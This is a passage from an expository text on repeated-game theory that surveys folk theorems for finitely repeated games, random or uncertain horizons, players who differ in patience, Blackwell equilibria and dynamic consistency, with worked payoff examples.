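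In one of Benoît and Krishna's examples, the second condition fails. There are three players, and players 2 and 3 always receive equal payoffs. The stage game has three equilibria, which give everyone 3, 2 or 1.5, and each player's minmax payoff is 0. But holding player 2 to 0 requires player 3 to choose an action that gives both of them 0 when another would give both of them 1, and holding player 3 to 0 requires the same of player 2.

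Benoît and Krishna analysed this example without randomised choices. *Emergence of Locally Suboptimal Behavior in Finitely Repeated Games* (Yang and Rinard, 2023) allows them and shows that players 2 and 3 average at least 0.5 per stage in every subgame perfect equilibrium, however long the game is. At any stage, either player 2 or player 3 can secure an expected payoff of at least 0.5 in that stage. The remaining stages form a shorter game and give at least the payoff of its worst equilibrium, so each added stage raises the worst total by at least 0.5.

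### Bringing players under control one after another

Benoît and Krishna suspected in 1985 that it might be enough for one player to have two stage equilibrium payoffs. Smith found the exact condition, which he calls recursively distinct Nash payoffs. His example is a game for three players. Player 1 chooses U, M or D, player 2 chooses l, m or r, and player 3 chooses L or R. These are the combinations that matter for the argument:

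| Choices (players 1, 2, 3) | Payoffs (players 1, 2, 3) |
|---|---|
| U, l, L | 2, 2, 3 |
| M, l, L | 2, 2, 2 |
| U, l, R | 2, 1, −1 |
| U, r, L | 2, 2, 2 |
| U, r, R | 0, −1, −1 |

Player 3 always gets more from L than from R in a single stage. In every stage equilibrium, players 1 and 2 get 2 each, while player 3 can get either 2 or 3. Only player 3 can therefore be rewarded or punished in the last stage for earlier play, so the 1985 theorem does not apply.

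The players can still use the last stages to make player 3 choose R earlier. Suppose that five stages remain and that players 1 and 2 choose U and l. Player 3 gets −1 from R and 3 from L, and so gains 4 at this stage by choosing L. If player 3 chooses R, the players choose (U, l, L) at the last four stages. Otherwise they choose (M, l, L), which lowers player 3's payoff by 1 at each of those stages and exactly offsets the gain. Player 2 gets 1 + 4 × 2 = 9 over the five stages, compared with 10 if the players choose (U, l, L) throughout. Player 2 thus has two equilibrium payoffs in the five-stage game, though only one in the stage game.

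The threat of a lower payoff for player 2 in the later stages then makes it possible to control player 1. If players 2 and 3 choose r and R, player 1 can get at most 0, by playing U. Player 2 gets −1 there but could get 1 by switching to l. The later stages must therefore be able to lower player 2's payoff by 2, which requires player 3 to choose R twice.

With these payoffs and the simple sum, player 1's payoff can vary in a game of ten stages, although Smith puts the minimum at nineteen. The players choose (U, r, R) at the first stage and (U, l, L) at the other nine. If player 2 deviates at the first stage, they choose (U, l, R) twice and then (U, l, L) seven times, which lowers player 2's payoff by exactly 2. If player 3 deviates at any stage, they choose (M, l, L) until the end. Player 3 is indifferent between joining the punishment of player 2, which gives −1 − 1 + 7 × 3 = 19, and refusing,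 which gives 3 + 8 × 2 = 19. Player 1 gets 18, compared with 20 when the players choose (U, l, L) at every stage.

The general procedure starts with the players who have at least two different payoffs in stage equilibria. Fixing these players' actions in two different ways leaves two smaller games for the others. Any of the others whose equilibrium payoffs differ between these two games join the group, and the procedure continues with the players who remain. The stage game has recursively distinct Nash payoffs if everyone eventually joins.

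Smith proved that in this case the players can approximate any feasible payoffs above the minmax levels. If several players' payoffs always rise and fall together, as in Benoît and Krishna's example, he replaces the minmax payoff with a higher level that Wen introduced in 1994. This is the lowest level to which the others can hold the group when any member may respond.

### One theorem for the simple sum and for patient players

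In Smith's theorem, for any target and any margin of error, there are a number of stages T₀ and a discount factor δ₀ < 1 such that the result holds for every T ≥ T₀ and every δ from δ₀ to 1 inclusive. It therefore covers both the undiscounted sum of payoffs (δ = 1) and slightly impatient players, and T and δ can vary independently within these ranges.

In the five-stage example, four losses of 1 no longer offset a gain of 4 when δ is slightly below 1, so player 3 would refuse to choose R. If five stages follow instead of four, the discounted losses total at least 4 when δ is about 0.93 or more. A few extra stages make every comparison strict under the simple sum, and strict comparisons over a fixed number of stages still hold when δ is close enough to 1.

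As with late defections in game A, what matters is how much a reward is worth to a player at the time of choosing. With δ = 0.99, a reward at stage 1,000 is almost worthless from the start of the game, but at stage 995 the few stages that follow have almost equal weights. Earlier in the game, the players rely on punishments that begin immediately.

The theorem assumes that the players see a common random draw at each stage and can base their choices on it. *Perfect folk theorems. Does public randomization matter?* examines this assumption for games between a player who cannot randomise and one who can. It identifies a class of these games where both the discounted and the undiscounted theorem hold with the draw, but the discounted one fails without it. In some of them, the undiscounted theorem holds even without the draw, so the simple sum and a discount factor just below 1 lead to different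 results.

Demeze-Jouatsa (2018), in *A note on "Necessary and sufficient conditions for the perfect finite horizon folk theorem"*, found a mistake in how Smith's proof handles games in which some players' payoffs always move together. In the counterexample, players 1 and 2 have identical payoffs, and the target average payoff is 1.5 for every player. Smith's strategies prescribe no response if player 1 deviates during a punishment that player 1 has provoked. Player 1 can therefore provoke the punishment deliberately and, while it lasts, choose an action that gives a payoff of 2. Repeating this gives player 1 that payoff in four out of every five stages, for an average of 1.6. Demeze-Jouatsa proves the theorem in a different way, which shows that it is correct.

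### All players or a fixed payoff for some

If the procedure stops before everyone has joined the group, the players left out receive their stage equilibrium payoff in every subgame perfect equilibrium. Smith proved this for any number of stages and any δ up to and including 1, so a longer game or more patient players would not change these payoffs. Either the players can approximate all the payoffs that the folk theorem allows, or at least one player always receives the same payoff.

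The proof extends the induction for game A, working back from the last stage. At each stage, the current actions of players outside the group don't affect their own future payoffs, so they choose best replies. Whatever the other players do, these best replies give them the same payoffs as before, since otherwise the procedure would have brought at least one of them into the group.

Smith's condition extends the 1985 theorem to few additional games. If one player has two different equilibrium payoffs, the other players do too, except in games with coincidences such as the many equal payoffs in his example. A small random change in the payoffs would remove these coincidences. Smith therefore described his contribution as mainly conceptual.

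He also remarked that the same condition determines when the folk theorem holds for Nash equilibria. This cannot be right, because Modica's game has only one stage equilibrium, yet players can cooperate in a Nash equilibrium until the second-to-last stage.

### A finite game followed by an end-game

In these constructions, the players use the last stages only to make some of them better or worse off. Benoît and Krishna (1996) therefore leave the form of the end-game open and specify only how severe a threat it allows. An end-game has a *threat of M* if it has a target equilibrium and, for each player, another equilibrium that gives that player a payoff at least M lower than the target does. These equilibria must be subgame perfect, so that the players are willing to carry out the threat.

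Their main theorem concerns T repetitions of a stage game followed by such an end-game. A threat of some size M, which depends only on the stage game, is enough for the folk theorem. As T grows and δ approaches 1, the equilibrium payoffs of the combined game fill the set of feasible payoffs above the minmax levels, or above Wen's levels if some players' payoffs move together.

A fixed threat can influence play in an arbitrarily long game, as in Game A with a prize at the end. Benoît and Krishna describe an end-game in which the players announce how to divide a sum of money. If their announcements agree, each player gets the announced share, and otherwise both get nothing.

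Suppose the prize is 3. In one equilibrium, both players announce equal shares and get 1.5 each. In another, each claims everything and gets nothing, and neither can do better by changing only their own announcement. The threat is therefore a loss of 1.5, the same as in game B with one closing stage. Under the simple sum, the players of game A can now cooperate at all T stages, since a player who defects at stage T gains 1 and then loses 1.5.

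Other targets may require a larger threat, which the players can build from the small one. If everyone has followed the plan, they cooperate for the twenty stages before the end-game. Otherwise they defect for those twenty stages and then leave the prize undivided. The difference to each player is 20 × 2 + 1.5 = 41.5. Payoffs in game A range from 0 to 4, so no player can gain more than 40 over ten stages. The larger threat is enough to make the players follow any plan for the ten stages before those twenty. In earlier stages, they have time to punish deviations within the game. In the revised version of the paper, Benoît and Krishna explain that the threat in the end-game only has to prevent the unravelling from starting.

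The theorem of 1985 follows quickly from this result. On the target path, the players go through every player's best and worst stage equilibrium in turn. To punish player i, they repeat player i's worst equilibrium. Each player's payoff is strictly higher on the target path because it includes that player's best equilibrium, so repeating the two sequences enough times produces a threat of any size. Benoît and Krishna derive Smith's theorem in the same way, after constructing two equilibrium payoffs for each player. They also apply the method to approximate equilibria and to infinitely repeated games with falling discount factors.

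Benoît and Krishna also treat games in which the players are slightly unsure about each other. With a small probability, each player is indifferent between all outcomes and so is willing to carry out any punishment. A player who departs from a path therefore runs a small risk of being punished, and this risk deters departures if the punishment phase is long enough. The models of Kreps and Wilson and of Milgrom and Roberts introduce such a doubt from the beginning. Benoît and Krishna need it only near the end, and the same doubt supports every target.

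The size of the threat needed also depends on how often the players move. Suppose that the payoffs of game A are for a whole year's play, and that the players move every day and do not discount. A player who defects on a single day gains 1/365, or about 0.003, so a prize of just over 0.006 at the end of the year is enough to sustain cooperation. Benoît and Krishna prove that any positive threat is enough if the players move sufficiently often. This result is useful for relationships that last a limited time, since the other theorems require the number of stages to grow without limit.

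The method works only if the end-game's payoffs become negligible compared with the rest, as they do under the average of a long finite game or under the discounted sum when T grows before δ approaches 1. Under the limit of means, no finite part of an endless game affects the payoff, so the end-game outweighs everything before it. The revised paper therefore excludes this criterion.

### When only some players can be threatened

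If Smith's condition fails, his theorem fixes the payoffs of the players outside the group but leaves open what the others can get. *A complete folk theorem for finitely repeated games* (Demeze-Jouatsa, 2020) answers this question for every game with complete information in which the players observe each other's past actions. It gives the exact limit of the set of pure-strategy subgame perfect equilibrium payoffs as the number of stages grows. It also covers mixed strategies if the players can observe the probabilities that the others used. A 2018 working paper of the same title extends the method to Nash equilibria.

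*Essays on finitely repeated games* (Demeze-Jouatsa, 2019), the thesis that contains this work, names recursive versions of feasibility and the minmax payoff as the main ingredients. Smith's argument suggests why they have to be recursive. Players whom nobody can threaten always choose a best reply in the current stage, which reduces the combinations of actions that can occur and may also remove some ways to punish a player.

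Yang and Rinard ask a narrower question, namely when the players can ever choose something other than a stage equilibrium. They give the following example, in which player 1 chooses the row:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 3, 1 | 0, 1 |
| **Down** | 2, 1 | 1, 1 |

Player 2 always gets 1, so player 2 cannot be threatened. Player 1 gets 3 in the equilibrium (Up, Left) and 1 in the equilibrium (Down, Right). When the game is played twice and the payoffs are added, the players can begin with (Down, Left), which is not an equilibrium of the stage game. Player 1 gives up 1 by playing Down at the first stage because the players then choose (Up, Left) at the second, whereas they choose (Down, Right) if player 1 plays Up.

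For two players who do not randomise, Yang and Rinard give the exact condition under which a subgame perfect equilibrium can include play that is not a stage equilibrium. If both players have at least two different stage equilibrium payoffs, it is enough that some pair of actions is not a stage equilibrium. If only one player does, there must be a pair of actions at which that player does not choose a best reply but the other does. If neither does, the players choose stage equilibria at every stage. A similar condition applies when players may randomise, and Yang and Rinard provide an algorithm that checks it. For more than two players, they give a sufficient condition and a separate necessary one, but no exact condition.

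The algorithm is useful because trying out longer and longer games may take forever. In another of their examples, the number α can be as low as one likes:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **a** | 3, 2 | α, 1 |
| **b** | 3, 2 | 2, 2 |
| **c** | α, 1 | 2, 2 |

Player 2 gets 2 in every stage equilibrium, and player 1 gets between 2 and 3. Since nobody can threaten player 2, player 2 always chooses a best reply. The players can therefore depart from the stage equilibria only if player 1 randomises between a and c, which player 1 will do only if later stages make up for the risk of getting α. Each later stage can add at most 1 to player 1's payoff. With α = −1000, Yang and Rinard's bounds imply that the players must play a stage equilibrium in every stage of a game with fewer than 501 stages, but can play otherwise in any game with more than 1,003.

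Their analysis uses the simple sum, and discounting changes the result. Player 1 needs at least 501 in compensation from the later stages. With δ = 0.99, an extra unit at every later stage is worth less than 0.99/(1 − 0.99) = 99 in total, however long the game lasts. At this discount factor, the players therefore never depart from the stage equilibria, although they can under the simple sum if the game is long enough.

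## Weights that fall, differ between players or come from an uncertain end

The simple sum gives every stage the same weight and the discounted sum uses the weights 1, δ, δ², …, but a player could multiply the stage payoffs by any other list of positive numbers w₁, w₂, w₃, … before adding them up. A player who considers defecting at stage t has to compare the gain at that stage with losses at later ones. The comparison depends on how much all the later stages together count relative to the current one:

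(w₍t+1₎ + w₍t+2₎ + …) / w₍t₎

This ratio is the weight of the future at stage t. In game A, a player who breaks off mutual cooperation gains 1 and then loses 2 at every later stage if the other responds with permanent defection. The threat is therefore enough if the weight of the future is at least 1/2 at every stage. (This assumes that players keep the same weights as the game goes on, unlike people with present bias, who overweight whatever stage they have reached.)

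| Weights | Weight of the future at stage t |
|---|---|
| Simple sum, T stages | T − t, which is 0 at the last stage |
| Endless game, constant δ | δ/(1 − δ) at every stage |
| Endless game, discount factors that fall towards 1/2 | falls towards 1 |
| Endless game, discount factors that fall towards 0 | falls towards 0 |

### A random end is a form of discounting

Suppose that after every stage the game continues with probability p and otherwise stops. The players reach stage 2 with probability p, stage 3 with probability p², and so on, so a player's expected total payoff is

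x₁ + px₂ + p²x₃ + …

If the game continues after each stage with probability p, a player's expected total payoff is a discounted sum with discount factor p. Players who don't discount therefore rank strategies as they would in an endless game with that discount factor, and the two games have the same subgame perfect equilibria. If the players also discount by δ, the weights are powers of pδ. Benoît and Krishna point out that treating p as a discount factor assumes that players maximise expected payoffs and that the chance of continuing is the same at every stage.

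In game A, the threat of permanent defection sustains cooperation if p is at least 1/3. With p = 1/3, the game lasts only 1.5 stages on average, and the chance that it reaches stage 21 is about one in 3.5 billion. The players can still cooperate at every stage they reach, because there is always a one-in-three chance of another stage. In a game of exactly a million stages, they never cooperate in a subgame perfect equilibrium. If everyone knew that the random game would stop after stage 100 at the latest, the weight of the future at stage 100 would be 0, and backward induction would rule out cooperation however likely the game was to continue before then.

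### Discount factors that fall towards one half

The chance of continuing, or the players' patience, may also change over time. Benoît and Krishna's endless prisoner's dilemma with falling discount factors, which shows that an endless horizon doesn't guarantee new equilibria, has these payoffs:

| | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| **C** | 2, 2 | −3, x |
| **D** | x, −3 | 0, 0 |

The discount factor for stage t is

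δ₍t₎ = 1/2 + γᵗ/2

where γ lies between 0 and 1, and the weight of a stage is the product of all the factors up to it. The factors fall towards 1/2 as t grows. The closer γ is to 1, the more slowly they fall, so that players can be as patient as one likes for as many stages as one likes.

If the factor were exactly 1/2 at every stage, the weight of the future would be 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1. Since the factors always exceed 1/2, the weight is above 1 at every stage, and it falls towards 1 as t grows. A player who defects while the other cooperates gains x − 2, but permanent defection then lowers that player's payoff by 2 at every later stage. Measured at the stage of the defection, these losses add up to twice the weight of the future, which is always more than 2 but approaches 2 as t grows. The threat therefore works at every stage exactly when x is at most 4. With x = 4 the players can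 cooperate from the first stage on, whatever γ is. When γ is close to 1, the players can reach any feasible payoffs that give each of them at least the minmax payoff, according to Benoît and Krishna.

With x = 5, the only equilibrium payoff is 0 for each player, for every γ. A defector now gains 3, so the threat of losing 2 per stage is no longer enough once the weight of the future drops below 1.5. The argument that no other plan helps is short if the players don't randomise. Whatever the other player does, defecting instead of cooperating raises a player's stage payoff by 3, from 2 to 5 or from −3 to 0. A player can also secure at least 0 at every later stage by defecting, and so will cooperate only if the later stages are worth at least 3. The two players' payoffs add up to at most 4 per stage, so with a weight of the future below 1.5 their later payoffs together are worth less than 6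 and cannot both be worth 3 or more. From then on, the players never cooperate at the same stage. Their payoffs therefore add up to at most 5 − 3 = 2 per stage, which is worth less than 3 in total, so neither player cooperates alone either. Both defect from that stage on after every history, and backward induction extends this to all earlier stages.

With γ = 0.99, the later stages together count about 16 times as much as the first. If the other player would otherwise cooperate forever, a player who defects at the first stage gains 3 and loses about 32. But the weight of the later stages relative to the current one falls below 1.5 at around stage 160. The players can foresee this, so they defect from the beginning.

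Benoît and Krishna argue that falling discount factors do not turn an endless game into a finite one, because the same factors allow a full range of equilibrium payoffs when x = 4. Both cases have infinitely many stages and weights, yet the results are opposite. The result depends on how the level to which the weight of the future eventually falls compares with the ratio of a defector's gain to the loss per stage, which is (x − 2)/2 here. Benoît and Krishna add that even theorists who prefer a model without an end have little reason to assume that the chance of continuing is constant.

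### Continuation chances that shrink to zero

In *Repeated Games with Asymptotically Finite Horizons* (1995), Bernheim and Dasgupta study games in which the discount factor falls to zero, for example because the chance of another stage does. No stage of such a game is certain to be the last. The effect of the falling discount factor depends on the stage game.

If each player has finitely many actions and the stage game has only one equilibrium, the players choose that equilibrium at every stage. Whenever they choose anything else, at least one of them can gain some fixed amount by deviating, and eventually the future has too little weight for any threat to offset this gain. Backward induction then rules out other choices at all earlier stages. In game A the gain is 1. A player's later payoffs lie between 1, which defecting always secures, and 4, so a threat can reduce the player's payoff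 by at most three times the weight of the future. Cooperation is therefore impossible once that weight is below 1/3 and, by backward induction, at every earlier stage too.

If the stage game has several equilibria, as game B does, the players can still choose between them based on earlier play. Benoît and Krishna consider T ordinary stages followed by an endless phase in which the chance of continuing tends to zero. They use this phase as the end-game and obtain a folk theorem as T grows and δ approaches 1.

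Stage games with a continuum of actions can behave differently even if their equilibrium is unique. Suppose each player contributes an amount s, which lowers the contributor's payoff by s² and raises the other player's by s. In a single stage both contribute nothing, although both would be better off with small contributions. A contribution of 0.01 lowers the contributor's payoff by only 0.0001 and raises the other player's by 0.01. When s is small, a player gains very little by withdrawing compared with the benefit of the other's contribution, so the threat of losing future contributions can sustain cooperation even if further play is unlikely.

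How unlikely it can be follows from a rough calculation. A player who stops contributing at stage t saves s₍t₎² and risks losing mainly the other's contribution at the next stage, which is worth δ₍t+1₎s₍t+1₎. The largest sustainable s₍t₎ is therefore about the square root of δ₍t+1₎s₍t+1₎. Applying this again and again gives a limit for the first contribution of about

δ₂^(1/2) × δ₃^(1/4) × δ₄^(1/8) × …

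If the chances of continuing are 10⁻², 10⁻³, 10⁻⁴ and so on, the exponents, weighted by 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, add up to 2/2 + 3/4 + 4/8 + … = 3, so the players can sustain a first contribution of about 10⁻³, or 0.001. If the chances are 10⁻², 10⁻⁴, 10⁻⁸ and so on, with the exponent doubling each time, the sum is 1 + 1 + 1 + …, which is infinite, so they can sustain no contribution. Bernheim and Dasgupta found a condition of this form. As Benoît and Krishna state it, the sum of 2⁻ᵗ ln δ₍t₎ over all stages must not fall to minus infinity. Under some smoothness assumptions, equilibria other than repetition of the stage equilibrium exist only if this condition holds.

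Even a contribution as small as 0.001 can matter, because in a continuous game with an inefficient equilibrium, a threat of any positive size in the end-game is enough for Benoît and Krishna's general theorem. If many ordinary stages come before the phase with vanishing chances, and those chances decline slowly, the players can approximate every payoff that the folk theorem allows.

### An end that is almost common knowledge

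A random end leaves all players equally ignorant, but in many relationships people know something about the end without knowing exactly what the others know. Business partners, for example, may know when they themselves plan to leave. Backward induction then runs into difficulty because it requires the number of stages to be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.

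Neyman's *Cooperation in repeated games* (1999) shows that, for any stage game, a very small departure from common knowledge of the number of stages T allows subgame perfect equilibria of the finitely repeated game to approximate any feasible payoffs that give each player at least the minmax payoff. The departure is small in three ways. The players always know T to within some fixed number K. With probability 1 − ε they know T exactly, and the chain "everyone knows that everyone knows" is then εT steps long. Finally, T differs from its expected value only by an exponentially small amount. Backward induction over a thousand stages uses a chain of about a thousand steps, so it cannot start if the chain breaks after ten, even though each player is almost certain of the length. An earlier paper, *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, proved a similar result for Nash equilibria when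 the players always know T to within one stage.

*Private Information about the Game Horizon* (Salmi, 2024) models a repeated prisoner's dilemma between two players. Each player knows the stage at which they will leave but not when the other will, and the game ends when the first player leaves. The chance that each player stays for another stage is always δ, independently of the other player, and there is no other discounting. A player who cooperates loses P and gives the other player a larger amount R. Game A has this form, with P = 1, R = 3 and an extra payoff of 1 for each player at every stage.

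Suppose both players cooperate until their own last stage but stop cooperating as soon as anyone defects. A player with two stages left gains P by defecting now. If the player cooperates instead, the other player will cooperate at the next stage, which is worth R, unless the other is also about to leave. The chance that the other leaves later is δ², so the player cooperates if δ² ≥ P/R, or δ² ≥ 1/3 in game A. The condition would be the same if neither player knew anything about the end, because the game would then continue with probability δ² after each stage. If the players knew each other's leaving dates, backward induction would again rule out cooperation.

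Salmi then assumes that the two leaving dates are identical with probability α and independent otherwise. A player with two stages left thinks that the other may also have two left, in which case the other will defect at the next stage whatever happens. The simple trigger strategy can work only if α is less than (R − P)/(R + P), which is 1/2 with the payoffs of game A. But for every α below 1, apart from a negligible set of values, Salmi finds an equilibrium in which average payoffs approach those of full cooperation as δ approaches 1. The players cooperate for a long time and begin to randomise as their own leaving dates come closer. During this phase, a player who sees the other cooperate thinks it more likely that the other will stay longer. At α = 1, defection is the only equilibrium outcome. The equilibrium concept is perfect Bayesian equilibrium, which extends subgame perfection to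 players with private information.

*Privately Observed Time Horizons in Repeated Games* (Renault 1997) studies finite two-player games in which each player knows an upper bound on the length but thinks the other may overestimate it. If the players discount little and enough stages remain, they can sustain any payoffs that give both more than a stage equilibrium does.

*Finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma experiments without a commonly known end* (2012) tests signals about the game's length in a laboratory. One player receives the true number of rounds and the other receives that number minus five. A player who sees 20 knows that either the game lasts 20 rounds and the other player saw 15, or it lasts 25 rounds and the other player saw 25. Mutual defection throughout and mutual cooperation until the second-to-last round are both subgame perfect outcomes, and many participants cooperated.

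### Players who differ in patience

So far, the players have used the same weights. If two players share a discount factor, any plan gives them discounted averages that they could also get by mixing stage outcomes, so the payoffs in the table limit what either player can gain by rearranging payoffs over time. If their discount factors differ, they can trade, with the impatient player taking more early on and the patient player taking more later.

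In this example of endless game A, player 1's discount factor is 0.5 and player 2's is 0.9. The table gives their discounted averages for three plans.

| Plan | Player 1 | Player 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both always cooperate | 3 | 3 |
| (D, C) once, then (C, C) forever | 3.5 | 2.7 |
| (D, C) twice, (C, C) once, then (C, D) forever | 3.38 | 3.16 |

With a common discount factor, player 2 could average at most 1.5 if player 1 averaged 3.5. The second plan gives player 2 an average of 2.7, and it is subgame perfect if the players respond to any departure with permanent defection. Player 2 gives up 1 at the first stage by cooperating against a defector, but would average only 1 by departing from the plan.

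The third plan is better for both players than permanent cooperation, but they cannot carry it out. From the fourth stage on, player 1 would get 0 forever but could get at least 1 per stage by defecting. By then player 1 already has the early payoffs, so they are no reason to keep to the plan.

*Repeated Games with Differential Time Preferences* (Lehrer and Pauzner, 1999) proves that trade over time can make more payoffs feasible in infinitely repeated two-player games, but that equilibria may support only some of them, no matter how patient the players are. An equilibrium plan must leave every player at least the minmax payoff from each stage onwards, so an average above that level at the start isn't enough. *Repeated Games Without Public Randomization* (Dasgupta and Ghosh, 2019) summarises a later theorem by Sugaya for any number of players. If the players' relative patience stays fixed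 while they all become more patient, the equilibrium payoffs approach the payoffs of plans that meet this requirement.

Dasgupta and Ghosh show that when discount factors can differ by any amount, some discount factors and sequence of actions give the players exactly any pair of average payoffs inside the smallest rectangle that contains all the stage payoffs. In game A, this rectangle runs from 0 to 4 for each player, so both players can average close to 4, although their payoffs in any single stage sum to at most 6. For example, if player 1 has a discount factor of 0.5 and player 2 has one of 0.999, player 1 can exploit player 2 for ten stages and then let player 2 do the same forever, which gives them averages of about 4.00 and 3.96.

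Player 1 would abandon this plan too. Dasgupta and Ghosh give a separate condition for the payoffs that subgame perfect equilibria can reach, and construct the strategies. The players first follow a finite path on which they trade early payoffs for later ones. If someone deviates, the others punish that player and then return to the same point on the path. The punishers receive their reward only after the path ends.

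The results above concern infinitely repeated games. Fujishige and Chen (2013) show that in finitely repeated two-player games, a longer horizon generally enlarges the set of feasible payoffs when the discount factors differ, because it gives the players more opportunities to trade. But the set of equilibrium payoffs need not grow. Whatever a player's discount factor, the later stages of finite game A still add the same amount to the payoff from each current action, so both players always defect. In game B with discount factors of 0.5 and 0.9, two closing stages of (E, E) are enough to support trade, so the players can begin with (D, C) and then cooperate until those stages.

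Players with a common discount factor can still trade if they are at different points in their lives. Kim and Morooka (2024), in *Characterizing the Feasible Payoff Set of OLG Repeated Games*, study players who live for a finite number of stages and overlap with older and younger ones. A given stage is early in one player's life and late in another's, so they weight its payoffs differently. The feasible set shrinks as the common discount factor rises, so more patient players have less scope for trade. At δ = 1, the set contains only mixtures of the stage payoffs. These results do not establish which payoffs equilibria can support.

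### Strategies that work for every high discount factor

Players may not know their own or each other's weights exactly. Maor and Solan (2014), in *Cooperation under Incomplete Information on the Discount Factors*, study two players who are unsure of each other's discount factor, and characterise when they can cooperate fully using grim trigger strategies. Cavounidis, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games*, use a stricter requirement. A strategy profile is a Blackwell equilibrium if it is an equilibrium for all discount factors above some level, including when players' factors differ. The name comes from a criterion that David Blackwell introduced in 1962 for problems with a single decision maker.

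An ordinary folk theorem allows a different profile for each discount factor, but a Blackwell equilibrium must be a single profile that works for all high enough discount factors. In endless game A the grim trigger qualifies, since it is an equilibrium for any discount factors of at least 1/3. Cavounidis and colleagues argue that such profiles suit players who are unsure how long a relationship will last, and groups such as firms or countries, whose members can all agree on the strategy if they are patient enough.

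The requirement mainly restricts randomising. A player randomises between two actions only if both are equally good, and in game A defecting always gives a payoff 1 higher than cooperating in the current stage. Suppose a player who cooperates receives a reward of 1.25 at the next stage. With δ = 0.8 the reward is worth exactly 1, so the player is willing to randomise. With δ = 0.9 it is worth 1.125 and the player strictly prefers to cooperate, while with δ = 0.7 it is worth 0.875 and the player defects.

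Spreading the reward over several stages does not solve the problem. Let d₀ be the difference between the current payoffs of two actions, and let d₁, d₂, … be the differences in expected payoff at the following stages. The player is indifferent if

d₀ + δd₁ + δ²d₂ + … = 0

If this holds for every δ in some interval, a standard theorem about power series implies that all the differences are zero, so the two actions give the same payoff in the current stage and the same expected payoff at each later stage.

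How much this matters depends on what the players can observe. If they see each other's actions (perfect monitoring), a folk theorem still holds, but the minmax level can be higher. Cavounidis and colleagues give an example in which player 2 can hold player 1 to 0.5 by randomising between two actions, one of which always gives player 2 more than the other. In a Blackwell equilibrium, player 2 can randomise only between actions that give player 2 the same current payoff, so can hold player 1 only to 0.75. Without randomising, the level is 1. Under a condition on how the payoffs can vary, the players can reach any feasible payoffs above these adjusted minmax levels.

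With public monitoring, the players observe only a common signal, such as a market price. In Cavounidis and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma, a good signal appears with probability 0.9 if both players cooperate, 0.8 if one defects and 0.1 if both defect. Patient players can reach equal payoffs of up to 1 each without randomising and about 1.04 each by randomising. Randomising helps because a defection is hard to detect when the other player cooperates but easy to detect when the other also defects. Players are willing to randomise only if the rewards match the discount factor exactly, so a Blackwell equilibrium cannot achieve this improvement.

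Even two actions with the same current payoff usually lead to different signals, and thus to different future play. In almost all games with public monitoring, players without a common random draw can therefore use only stage equilibria and pure actions. A folk theorem also holds for equilibria restricted in this way, but it needs stronger assumptions about how well the signals distinguish deviations.

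Under private monitoring, each player observes a signal that the other does not see. Suppose that the players' signals are independent given the actions, and that every signal is always possible. Then, in a class of games that includes the prisoner's dilemma, the only Blackwell equilibrium outcome is the stage equilibrium at every stage. A bad signal gives the player who is supposed to punish no information about whether the other expects a punishment, so it does not change which action is better. The player will respond to the signal only if punishing and not punishing are equally good, which again requires rewards that fit one particular discount factor. In 2004, Matsushima proved a folk theorem for the prisoner's dilemma with the same type of signals and discount factors that the players know.

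This negative result requires that players can never be indifferent between actions in the current stage. Cavounidis and colleagues show what can happen without this condition in a game where two players choose between "hawk" and "dove". Two hawks get 0 each, two doves get 4 each, and a hawk gets 5 against a dove, who gets 1. In one equilibrium of the stage game, each player chooses hawk half the time. In the repeated game, the players can choose dove at odd stages and, at even stages, respond to their signals so that each still chooses hawk half the time on average. A player who chose hawk at an odd stage would gain 1 but face a hawk much more often at the next stage, and so lose about 1.33 there. These strategies form an equilibrium for all sufficiently high discount factors.

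Cavounidis and colleagues' results concern infinitely repeated games, but finite games can also have equilibria that do not depend on the exact discount factor. For example, cooperating in game B and then playing (E, E) for one final stage is an equilibrium whenever δ is high enough.

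## Dynamic consistency: carrying one ranking through the game or starting afresh

A payoff criterion ranks whole sequences of stage payoffs, but a player who has reached stage 5 can influence only the payoffs from then on. The player can rank the remaining possibilities by applying the criterion either to whole histories, including past stages, or to the remaining stages alone, as if the game were just beginning. Both methods give the same order under the simple sum, the average and the discounted sum with a constant δ. Under some other criteria they give different orders, and whether a strategy profile is subgame perfect can then depend on the method.

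### Inherited and fresh rankings

In Osborne and Rubinstein's textbook, each player uses one ranking of whole histories throughout the game. After a history h, a player prefers continuation a to continuation b if they prefer h followed by a to h followed by b. Sakahara and Sato use the same definition for their repeated games. A player who starts afresh instead ignores h and applies the payoff criterion only to the continuation.

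Suppose a player has received payoffs of 4 and 1 in the first two stages of a four-stage game and can get either 3 and 3 or 4 and 1 in the last two.

| Criterion | Inherited: 3, 3 | Inherited: 4, 1 | Fresh: 3, 3 | Fresh: 4, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple sum | 11 | 10 | 6 | 5 |
| Average | 2.75 | 2.5 | 3 | 2.5 |
| Discounted sum, δ = 0.9 | 9.52 | 8.87 | 5.7 | 4.9 |

The player prefers 3, 3 in every row. As in the backward induction proof, the past adds the same constant to both inherited values and discounting multiplies the continuation payoffs by 0.81, so the order stays the same. The difference between the two continuations shrinks from 0.8 to 0.65 in the last row, but this matters only if players ignore small losses.

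A ranking is dynamically consistent if a plan that is best when the player makes it is still best, by the player's later ranking, when the time comes to carry it out. An inherited ranking is always dynamically consistent because the player uses the same ranking throughout, but a fresh ranking may not be.

Strotz's *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955) works out when people who keep reconsidering their plans will stick to them. Suppose the weight of a payoff depends only on how far away it is, with weight 1 for the present, λ₁ for next year and λ₂ for the year after. Someone dividing spending between 1957 and 1958 gives these years the weights λ₁ and λ₂ in 1956, but 1 and λ₁ in 1957. The relative weight of the two years stays the same only if λ₂/λ₁ = λ₁, which means λ₂ = λ₁². Repeating the argument for later years gives the weights 1, δ, δ², and so on, where δ =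 λ₁. With any other weights, the person will change their mind about some choices even if nothing unexpected happens.

This result concerns weights that depend on how far away a date is, which Strotz contrasts with weights that depend on the date itself. Someone may care especially about drinking champagne on 26 September because it is their birthday, and that reason does not become stronger as the day approaches. Weights attached to particular stages can therefore be as irregular as one likes without giving a player a reason to revise a plan. Benoît and Krishna's falling discount factors are an example.

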